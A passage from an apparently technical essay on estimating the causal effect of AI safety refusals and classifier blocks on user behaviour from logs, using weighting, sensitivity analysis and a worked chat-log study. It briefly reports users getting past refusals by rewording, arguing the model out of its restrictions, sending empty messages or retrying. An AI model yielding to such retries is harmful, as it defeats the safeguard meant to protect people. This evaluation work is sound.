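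Ben-Michael and colleagues separate two kinds of balance for such data. Suppose the outcome without the measure in group g is a level η_g plus (β + δ_g)·φ(x), where β holds slopes common to all groups and δ_g holds the group's departures from them. The bias in the weighted control mean is then

Σ_g η_g × (control weight in g − treated share in g)

\+ β·(overall imbalance in φ)

\+ Σ_g (treated share in g) × δ_g·(imbalance in φ within g).

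Weights can match the overall averages exactly and still leave the last line large. For instance, risky prompts from the security firm might stand in for risky prompts that the classifier blocked in a homework app.

The framework offers two remedies. Hierarchical balancing weights match the overall feature averages exactly, give each group the same share of weight among controls as among the treated, and then minimize the imbalance within groups. They can't use a group in which everyone or no one was treated. Mundlak balancing weights replace each group's identity with summaries of the group, such as its average features and the share of its members who were treated. They can keep every group, but only by assuming that these summaries capture everything about the group that confounds the comparison.

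One application is to estimate the effect of surgery for liver, pancreas and gallbladder emergencies on the risk of death or a prolonged stay, using data on 143,415 patients in 540 hospitals.

| Weights | Estimated effect of surgery on that risk | ESS of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost 9% lower | 36,786 |
| Balancing weights, patient features only | about 3% higher | 19,348 |
| IPW with a separate level for each hospital | close to the unweighted figure | 31,124 |
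| Hierarchical balancing weights | about zero | 4,775 |
| Mundlak balancing weights | small, not significant | 6,623 |

The IPW model, the standard approach for grouped data, had the highest effective sample size of the four weighting methods but hardly reduced the imbalance within hospitals. The true effect of the surgery is unknown, but this kind of IPW also did poorly in a simulation with 100 groups of about 50 cases. When a hidden group trait affected both treatment and outcome, it was more biased than balancing weights that ignored the groups. Mundlak weights stayed nearly unbiased at every level of confounding. Hierarchical weights did well under moderate confounding but showed some bias when confounding was strongest or absent.

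For safety logs, a provider's API customers are the most promising groups, since there may be thousands of them with both blocked and unblocked prompts. Surfaces are harder to use as groups. If the classifier covers all of one surface and none of another, there is no comparison to make within either, and two or three surfaces are too few for summaries to replace their identity. Comparing blocked and unblocked conversations from the same user would remove confounding by that person's stable traits, but the framework assumes no interference, meaning that blocking one conversation doesn't affect the outcome of another, and interference is common between one user's conversations.

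### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Some confounders are traits of individual users that the logs don't record, such as the persistence of people who learn to disguise their requests. A sensitivity analysis calculates how much such a trait could change the estimated effect.

Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya use the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Let e(x, y) be the chance of treatment for a case with features x whose outcome without the measure would be y. If there is no hidden confounding, y makes no difference and e(x, y) = e(x). The model allows a difference, but limits it:

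1/L ≤ [e(x, y)/(1 − e(x, y))] / [e(x)/(1 − e(x))] ≤ L.

A control's ATT weight is its odds of treatment, so this means its true weight lies between 1/L and L times its estimated weight. At L = 1 there is no hidden confounding.

Take four controls with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and outcomes 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their weighted mean is 0.6. With L = 2, the highest possible mean comes from doubling the weights of the controls with outcome 1 and halving the others:

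(0.8 + 0.4)/(0.8 + 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.86.

Doing the reverse gives 0.3/1.1 = 0.27. If the treated group's mean is 0.3, the estimated effect is −0.3, but with L = 2 it could be anywhere from −0.56 to +0.03. For outcomes that aren't yes/no, the analyst sorts the controls by outcome, then multiplies the weights of those with outcomes above some cutoff by L and divides the weights of those below it by L. Trying every cutoff finds the extremes.

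For a yes/no outcome, multiplying and dividing the odds of the weighted mean by L² gives the two limits. The estimated effect could therefore be zero once L reaches the square root of the odds ratio between the two groups. In the invented logs from the first section, 27.5% of blocked users continued, against an estimated 33% without the block, so the odds ratio is 1.30 and its square root is 1.14. A hidden trait that changed the odds of a block by 14% could account for the whole effect of −5.5 points if it were related to the outcome in the worst possible way.

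To account for sampling noise, Soriano and colleagues compute the lowest and highest estimates in every bootstrap resample. Their interval runs from a low percentile of the lowest estimates to a high percentile of the highest. They report the smallest L at which this interval includes zero. It was about 5.5 for the effect of eating a lot of fish, rather than a little, on mercury in the blood. For the effect of a job-training programme on earnings it was 1.01, so almost any hidden confounder could overturn the result. Such a low figure can partly reflect sampling noise, because when an interval barely excludes zero, a slightly larger L is enough to include it.

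A value of L is hard to judge on its own, so Soriano and colleagues also express the error as the imbalance in the hidden trait multiplied by the trait's effect on the outcome. For example, an error of 5.5 points could come from a trait on which the groups differ by half a standard deviation and which moves the outcome by 11 points per standard deviation. The analyst can compare these numbers with those for recorded features such as past refusals. It is fairer to use the recorded features' imbalance before weighting, because the weights are not designed to balance a hidden trait.

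L also has to cover mistakes in the propensity model. In the harder version of the risk-score example, logistic regression gave the only control a weight of 19 when it should have been 60, an error of about a factor of three even without a hidden confounder. The method also doesn't fix poor overlap. The proof in Soriano and colleagues requires the weights to be bounded and to approach the true ones, and in the simulation by Zhao and colleagues, the nominal 90% intervals failed up to 33.7% of the time when overlap was poor and L was large.

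A single limit L for everyone fits safety logs poorly. The classifier reads the full text, so two prompts with identical features may have a 1% and a 99.9% chance of being blocked. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (Cui and Li, 2025) assumes the limit holds for most cases but allows a chosen share to be confounded to any degree, including cases that were certain to be treated or certain not to be. This allows unconfoundedness and overlap to fail together, which is likely when a provider leaves the classifier's score out of the features.

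However, Cui and Li's method bounds the overlap-weighted effect, not the ATT. They chose this target because an average effect that includes cases certain to be treated could take any value if the outcome is unbounded. Whether a user writes again is a bounded outcome, so a provider that wants the ATT can still use the cruder bounds from the previous section.

### Placebo checks

A provider can also run a placebo check on its own logs, using an outcome that the measure could not have changed, as the blood-pressure study did.

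One candidate is an outcome from before the treatment, such as whether the user came back in the week before the flag. The analyst first has to remove that week's activity from the features and recompute the weights. If the weights balance it, the estimated effect is zero by construction and the check can't fail. The check is then somewhat harsh, because the final weights will also adjust for that week's activity.

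The other kind of placebo is a later outcome that the measure can't affect but that hidden traits might. For paying users, one possible placebo outcome is a report that the card used to open the account was stolen. A refusal can't cause that, but throwaway accounts set up for abuse would have more such reports. If blocked users have more of them than the weighted controls, the features don't capture some difference between the two groups.

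A placebo estimate needs an interval as well as a significance test. An estimate of 1 point with an interval from −9 to 11 does not rule out a bias as large as the main effect of 5.5 points. With poor overlap, most placebo intervals will be that wide, because they depend on the same few controls. Subtracting the placebo estimate from the main estimate is rarely safe, because it removes the bias only if the hidden trait shifts both outcomes by the same amount.

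### What to report

Anyone publishing an estimate of this kind should state:

- what counted as treatment, where the controls came from, the dates, and the versions of the classifier and chat model;
- whether the target was the ATT or the effect in some other group, with the number and risk scores of any treated cases left out;
- the features, when the provider measured them, and the balance functions and tolerances;
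- balance before and after weighting, with the whole distribution of the risk score;
- the ESS, and the share of the weight on the five heaviest controls;
- how the standard error was computed, which unit the bootstrap resampled, and how many resamples failed;
- the largest plausible bias from leftover imbalance, next to the standard error;
- the value of L at which the conclusion changes, compared with the strongest recorded features;
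- every placebo check the analyst ran, including the failures;
- who or what labelled the refusals and outcomes, and how often those labels were wrong in a sample that people checked.

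## A worked case: what refusals do to users of deployed chat models

RAW (Kireyev, November 2026) estimates the ATT from real chat logs, so it shows what poor overlap looks like outside a simulation. The treatment is a refusal by the chat model rather than a block by a separate classifier, and most of the study's overlap comes from that choice of treatment.

### The data

The study covers 354,127 English-language conversations with 15 models, taken from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a research site where people tried out different models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. Kireyev analysed each model separately on each source and split WildChat into general traffic and a larger sample of risky prompts, which makes 19 groups.

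A conversation is treated if the model's first reply is a refusal. The outcome is 1 if the user sends another message after that reply, even an empty one, and 0 otherwise. The features are a 1,024-dimensional embedding of the opening prompt and the prompt's risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool. The analysis includes only prompts with a risk score above 0.01, because refusals are concentrated there. A language model labelled the refusals for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

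The features include no information about the user, such as past refusals or frequency of use, though most analyses of safety logs should include both. The argument for omitting them here depends on why a model refuses some prompts and answers others.

### Chance as a source of overlap

A chat model draws each word at random from a list of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal in one conversation and an answer in another. If two people send identical prompts to the same model at the same settings, only chance decides which of them gets the refusal, so their histories can't confound the comparison. In one case from the logs, Vicuna-13b, an open chat model, got the same request for a violent gangster's speech in two conversations. It refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who wrote again.

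How often this happens depends on the prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, five times at each temperature. At temperature 1.0, which WildChat also used, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers, depending on the model. The other prompts got the same label all five times, but a model might still sometimes answer the ones it refused, since a prompt with a 90% chance of refusal would draw five refusals in a row 59% of the time. The variation was concentrated in borderline requests. Across all temperatures, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 replies agreed, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. Chance therefore supplies plenty of controls for borderline prompts but few for the most clearly harmful ones.

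Most of the prompts that RAW compares are also only similar. As a check, Kireyev matched pairs of prompts with almost the same embedding. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4-Turbo, these pairs gave a loss of 11.7 percentage points, close to the main method's 13.4. For the January 2024 version, they gave a loss of 3.3 points, with an interval that includes zero, compared with the main method's 9.8. Both January estimates could be right, because the pairs cover only some of the refused prompts. Still, the matched pairs are the comparison closest to random assignment, and they support the main method's larger estimate only for the November version.

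### One conversation through the formula

The main method combines inverse probability weights with an outcome model. RAW's main text prints the formula for the ATE, which would measure the effect of refusing every risky prompt. An analyst who wants the ATT should copy the version in the appendix, where each conversation contributes

(Y − m̂₀(x))/p if the model refused,

−[ê(x)/(1 − ê(x))] × (Y − m̂₀(x))/p if it answered.

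Here p is the share of conversations with a refusal, ê(x) is the estimated propensity score, and m̂₀(x) is the predicted chance that the user continues after an answer. The estimated ATT is the average of all the contributions. The first line compares what refused users did with the prediction, and the second corrects the prediction using what answered users did.

Kireyev works through this calculation for one prompt from a set of 36,410 conversations with the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo, where p is 0.1632. A user asked for an episode of an invented children's series in which a girl hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused and the user left. The predicted chance that the user would have continued after an answer was 0.293, so this conversation contributes (0 − 0.293)/0.1632, or about −1.8.

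In another conversation the model answered the same prompt, and that user left too. With ê = 0.497 and m̂₀ = 0.371, the contribution is

−(0.497/0.503) × (0 − 0.371)/0.1632 ≈ +2.2.

It is positive because a user leaving after an answer suggests that the outcome model overestimates how many people stay. Averaging all 36,410 contributions gives −0.134, a loss of 13.4 points.

The same prompt has two propensity scores, 0.559 in the first conversation and 0.497 in the second, because each score comes from a model fitted to a different part of the data. Both look too low. The prompt appears ten times in the log, and GPT-4-Turbo refused it nine times. If the true chance of refusal were 0.559, nine or more refusals in ten would happen only 2.6% of the time. The one answered conversation got a weight of 0.99, but the observed odds of nine refusals to one answer would give it a weight of 9. With that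 weight, and the same prediction for all ten conversations, m̂₀ would cancel out, leaving a plain comparison of the nine refused users with the one who got an answer. This single published example shows how far a model with 1,025 features can miss the odds for a particular prompt, but not that the scores are wrong in general.

### The estimates

Thirteen of the 19 groups met Kireyev's conditions for a precise estimate: at least 500 refusals, an ESS of at least 100 and a 95% interval no more than 12 points wide. Seven of the 13 show a significant loss.

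| Model and source | Refused | Answered | ATT in points (95% interval) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023, risky WildChat | 884 | 20,516 | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) | 51% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, November 2023, risky WildChat | 5,943 | 30,467 | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) | 49% |
| Vicuna-33b, LMSYS | 600 | 7,154 | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) | 40% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, January 2024, risky WildChat | 2,311 | 22,458 | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) | 32% |
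| GPT-4o, general WildChat | 540 | 5,282 | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) | 42% |
| Vicuna-13b, LMSYS | 537 | 1,670 | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) | 24% |
| GPT-4o, risky WildChat | 1,952 | 13,014 | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) | 29% |

The last column divides the loss by the estimated share of refused users who would have continued after an answer. For the March 2023 GPT-4, about 34% would have continued after an answer, and about 17% continued after the refusal. GPT-4o's loss of 2.9 points on risky prompts is more than a quarter of the roughly 10% of refused users who would have continued after an answer.

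The intervals for the other six groups include zero. One of these groups is Llama-13b, a base model without safety training, with an estimate of +0.3 points (−1.2 to 1.8). Kireyev takes this as a sign that people react badly mainly to refusals from safety-trained models. It may also be that a base model's answers are often poor, so users lose little when it refuses.

Differences between the groups are less certain than the losses themselves. The loss falls from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points over three successive versions of GPT-4, but the intervals overlap widely and each version had different users. GPT-4o's loss is 4.7 points larger on general traffic than on risky prompts. If the two samples were independent, that difference would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it could be due to chance.

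Adjustment changed some estimates a lot, and not always in the same direction. The selection bias below is the raw gap minus the ATT.

| Model and source | Raw gap | Estimated ATT | Implied selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koala-13b, LMSYS | −21 | −3.1 | −18 |
| GPT-4o-mini, risky WildChat | +2 | −4.9 | +7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, risky WildChat | +13 | +8.2 | +5 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat, LMSYS | −16 | −24.5 | +8.5 |
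| Claude-1, LMSYS | −11 | −25.1 | +14 |

Koala-13b fits the pattern from the first section, in which the raw gap exaggerates the loss. In the other four rows, the estimates imply that the refused users, if answered, would have continued more often than the answered users did. The last two groups failed the precision conditions, and Kireyev attributes their large estimates to poor overlap. Even so, a provider shouldn't assume that the raw gap always exaggerates the loss from a refusal.

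### Repeated users and retries

The GPT-3.5-turbo estimate is +8.2 points, but its 95% interval, clustered by user, runs from −5.9 to 22.2, so the data don't settle whether refusals make people write more. Clustering matters because the 29,936 conversations come from 10,130 users, whom Kireyev identified by scrambled IP addresses. It multiplies the standard error by 6.55; treating every conversation as independent would give an interval of 6.0 to 10.3.

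The variance therefore grows by a factor of 43, so the log provides about as much information as 700 independent conversations. If everyone had contributed the average of about three conversations, clustering could at most have tripled the variance, so a small number of people must account for much of this log.

LMSYS has no user identifiers, so Kireyev clustered its conversations by groups of near-identical prompts. In the GPT-3.5-turbo group, clustering by prompt group gives an interval of 0.3 to 16.0, which is much narrower than the interval from clustering by user. The intervals for the LMSYS groups may therefore be too narrow as well. A standard error 26% larger would make Vicuna-13b's loss statistically insignificant.

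Kireyev also had a language model classify 3,046 messages that users sent after a refusal. Among those that weren't empty, 58% repeated or reworded the request and 20% tried to talk the model out of its restrictions, compared with 6.5% after an answer. In the GPT-3.5-turbo group, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model reply again, and the new reply often contained what it had just refused to write. The extra messages therefore reflect persistence, and Kireyev argues that the loss of satisfied users is at least as large as estimated.

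A refusal can also look worse than it was when the user retries in a new conversation, because the log then shows a refused conversation that ended and an answered one that continued, although the user never left. This could be common, since 77% to 84% of the matched pairs in the three largest risky WildChat groups came from a single IP address.

Pairing prompts from different users should remove the problem. For the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo, this raised the estimated loss from 11.9 to 27.6 points, though we would expect a decrease from removing this bias. However, prompts from different users matched less closely, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. WildChat's identifiers would also allow an analysis with the user as the unit.

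### Hidden confounders and wrong labels

RAW's sensitivity analysis uses matched pairs in which one user continued and the other left. If refusals had no effect, the refused user would have left in about half of these pairs. If a hidden trait could make the odds of a refusal up to Γ times higher for one member of a pair than for the other, that share could reach Γ/(1 + Γ) without any effect, which is 75% at Γ = 3. Kireyev reports the value of Γ at which the result stops being significant. If the refused user left in 32 of 40 such pairs, that value would be about 2.

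The limit L in the previous section compares one case with the average for its features. Two cases with the same features could then differ by a factor of up to L², so a Γ of 3 corresponds to an L of about 1.7.

Γ exceeded 3 in six of the 13 main groups, but for three of them (Koala-13b, Vicuna-33b and GPT-4o-mini on general traffic) the value comes from pairs matched on the risk score alone. One such pair, from another group, matches a request for code to destroy the world with a medical exam question. For Koala-13b, this matching gives a loss of 16.0 points, whereas the main method gives 3.1. The content of the prompts explains most of the 16 points, even though a hidden confounder would have to be strong to explain them away. The other three values of Γ are more convincing because their pairs also match on content. They are 6.3 for the March 2023 GPT-4, 3.3 for the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo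 and 3.2 for GPT-4o on general traffic.

The refusal labels contain errors too. A second labelling model, WildGuard, agreed with the first on 89% of replies. With WildGuard's labels alone, the losses for the three GPT-4 versions are 13.8, 11.8 and 6.8 points, all still significant. Vicuna-13b's loss falls from 7.1 points to an insignificant 1.8, while the base model's estimate becomes a significant loss of 2.4 points.

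Kireyev also used a formula to calculate what share of refusal labels would have to be false to erase each of the seven significant losses, assuming that every user behind a false label had left. The results range from 24% to 51%. The formula overstates these shares because it holds the estimate for the answered users fixed. When Kireyev changed the labels and repeated the whole analysis for the January 2024 GPT-4-Turbo, 17.6% was enough to erase the loss, compared with 31.5% from the formula. The lower figure is still 3.9 times the rate of disagreement between the two labelling models.

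The opposite error, labelling a refusal as an answer, does more damage where overlap is poor. Suppose a model refuses 995 of 1,000 very risky prompts and the labeller mistakes 1% of those refusals for answers. About ten refused conversations then join the five real controls, so two-thirds of the most heavily weighted controls are actually treated cases. This pulls the estimate towards zero and makes overlap look better than it is. Larsen found that such errors can be random. For 154 prompts, one of the four models gave five word-for-word identical replies, and the labelling model gave those replies mixed labels for 9 of the prompts. Someone should read the most heavily weighted controls before relying on them.

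### Llama-2-13b-chat

Meta's Llama-2-13b-chat refused 1,608 of its 2,365 risky prompts and answered 757. Nearly half of the 2,365 have an estimated propensity score above 0.9. The estimates vary widely:

| Method | Estimated effect in points |
|---|---|
| Raw gap | about −16 |
| Pairs matched on content and risk score | −14.5 |
| Pairs matched on risk score only | −22.4 |
| Main method | −24.5 (−36.1 to −12.9) |
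| Main method, scores from 0.1 to 0.9 only | −18.0 |

A rough calculation shows how little evidence there is. Suppose 1,100 conversations have scores above 0.9 and the scores are accurate. At most 110 of them got an answer, and those 110 have to represent at least 990 refused conversations, over 60% of the treated group. The controls' ESS would be about 270 if the weights were equal within each range of scores, and lower if they were uneven.

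RAW reports an ESS of 698 for this group, but that is the ESS of the refused conversations, which would matter for the ATE. The ATT reweights only the controls, so it depends on the controls' ESS. The study's minimum ESS of 100 therefore doesn't test the overlap needed for the ATT, which is its own target. Llama-2-13b-chat met that minimum and failed only because its interval was 23 points wide. The AUC doesn't show the problem either. It is 0.90 both for this group and for the November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo, which has five answered conversations for every refused one.

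If the effect is −18.0 points where scores are moderate, an overall figure of −24.5 implies roughly −29 points for the refused conversations with scores above 0.9. That is possible, but the evidence for it is about a hundred answered conversations and an outcome model's predictions. Kireyev considers the full estimate an over-correction. The interval contains both the raw gap and the trimmed estimate, so we can't tell from these logs whether that is right.

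### Re-running the model

The provider of a model that samples its replies at random can measure the propensity score directly, which is rarely possible in medicine. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026), each sampled reply is a "micro experiment", and the analyst resends the logged prompt to the same model to see what else it might have produced. The method is meant for features of content such as tone, but it also suits refusals. The score is measured for the exact prompt, so the analyst doesn't need an embedding to estimate it. Users' hidden traits no longer confound the comparison either, as long as the log contains everything the model read.

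Estimating the score from the number of refusals in a fixed number of runs gives biased weights, because the weight is a nonlinear function of the score. Athey and colleagues avoid this bias by running the prompt until the type of reply in the log has occurred r times. The total number of runs divided by r is an unbiased estimate of one over the probability of that type. For an answered conversation, subtracting 1 from this estimate gives the number of refusals divided by r, which is an unbiased estimate of the ATT weight, e(x)/(1 − e(x)).

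With r = 5, a prompt with a 90% chance of refusal needs 50 runs on average, and its estimated weight has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 4.2. Prompts the model nearly always refuses need many runs, but few of them are among the controls. A prompt with score e gets an answer, and so becomes a control, with probability 1 − e, and it then needs 5/(1 − e) runs on average. The average is therefore about five runs per conversation in the log, or about 11,800 runs in total for Llama-2-13b-chat.

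The weights of Llama-2-13b-chat are public, so anyone can still run it. But LMSYS let users change the temperature and didn't record their choices, so the new replies might not follow the same probabilities as the logged ones. Athey and colleagues propose checking whether, among prompts that the model refuses in 70% of new runs, about 70% were refused in the log.

Accurate propensity scores would remove the bias from a poor model, but they wouldn't add any controls, so Athey and colleagues still trim cases with scores near 0 or 1.

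### What balancing weights would change

No published study appears to have applied balancing weights to AI safety logs, and RAW didn't use them either. For Llama-2-13b-chat, exact balance on all the features is generally impossible, even with negative weights. The weights would have to match 1,025 averages and sum to one, which makes 1,026 equations with only 757 unknowns.

Non-negative weights can balance the groups exactly only if the target lies in the controls' convex hull, as *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (2026) proves for comparisons between one treated unit and a weighted average of others. Having more controls than features doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the answered prompts were spread symmetrically around the refused group's average, which is more favorable than any real log. By a standard result in geometry, an even chance that the hull contains the target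 would still require twice as many controls as features, or about 2,050. Koala-13b has only 1,533 controls and Vicuna-13b has 1,670. The November 2023 GPT-4-Turbo has 30,467, so exact balance may be possible there. If it is, the double robustness that Zhao and Percival proved would apply, provided that either the chance of continuing or the log-odds of a refusal is linear in the embedding.

The analyst could instead allow some imbalance in each feature, but the usual tolerance of 0.1 standard deviations is far too loose for an embedding. If the 1,024 numbers in the embedding are uncorrelated, the groups can differ by 0.1 standard deviations on each number and by 0.1 × √1,024 = 3.2 standard deviations on a combination of them. A single number rarely means anything, but the combination could be the topic of the prompt. *Mahalanobis balancing* (Dai, 2022) replaces the separate tolerances with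 one limit on the overall imbalance, which controls every combination and leaves only one threshold to choose. The risk score should still have its own tight tolerance, because an overall limit could leave it imbalanced.

Reducing the features is probably the better option. *Forest Kernel Balancing Weights* (2025) uses a random forest guided by the outcome to measure how similar cases are, reduces these similarities to a moderate number of components, and balances the components along with the original features. *Data adaptive covariate balancing for causal effect estimation for high dimensional data* (2025) makes the similarity depend on treatment as well as outcome, but demonstrates the method with only 50 and 200 features, far fewer than RAW has.

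Choosing features by looking at outcomes can lead to overfitting. *Cross-Balancing for Data-Informed Design and Efficient Analysis of Observational Studies* (2025) addresses this by selecting features in one part of the data and computing weights in the other. In its study of binge drinking and blood pressure, adding more candidate features made the intervals only slightly longer.

With 757 controls for Llama-2-13b-chat, an analyst could realistically balance the risk score, its square, the predicted chance of continuing and perhaps 30 components of the embedding.

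Balancing weights would make it easier to see where the estimate comes from. RAW reports the number of refusals, the AUC, the ESS and Γ with each estimate, but not the feature averages after weighting. A balance table would show whether the answered conversations, once weighted, were as risky as the refused ones. But the optimiser would still have to put large weights on the same hundred or so answered conversations, or combine less similar prompts whose averages happen to match.

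The choice of weights would probably matter less in the 13 main groups, where dropping extreme scores changed the estimate by a median of 1.0 point. The choice of features may matter more than the choice between the two kinds of weight. The main conclusions of *Forest Kernel Balancing Weights* stayed the same when it replaced balancing weights with weights from a logistic regression on the same features.

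### What does not carry over to a classifier

Re-running a fixed-threshold classifier on a logged prompt would give the same result every time, and matching near-identical prompts would yield few pairs with different results. The Nextdoor filter had no sampling variation to exploit, and Grüning and Katsaros obtained their comparison by randomising about 100,000 users in each trial.

An embedding doesn't restore the missing variation. Neubrander and colleagues proved that the share of cases with propensity scores between α and 1 − α is at most R/α, where R is the lowest error rate with which any model could predict the treatment from the features. If a model can predict the classifier's verdicts from an embedding with 1% error, at most 10% of conversations have scores between 0.1 and 0.9. They studied texts that are themselves the treatment, but the bound holds for any features.

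Classifiers that screen replies are a partial exception. The chat model may answer the same prompt with a dangerous reply in one conversation and a harmless one in another, so only some of the users who send it are blocked. But the blocked users would have seen a dangerous reply, while the others saw a harmless one, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of the block. Adding the reply to the features would correct this but remove the overlap, because the reply determines whether the classifier blocks it.

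RAW's outcome is also much easier to measure than harm prevented. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, describes a user who switched to Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT. In ChatGPT's logs, that person would look the same as someone who gave up.

Even within one service, a chance refusal and a fixed block can have very different effects on harm. Suppose a model answers a dangerous prompt half the time and a determined user will send it up to five times. After one refusal, the user still has a 94% chance of getting an answer in the remaining four attempts, so that refusal prevented very little. A fixed classifier would block the same text all five times, and the user would have to find wording that it doesn't recognise. An analyst who used chance refusals to estimate how much harm such a classifier prevents could therefore conclude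 that it prevents almost none.
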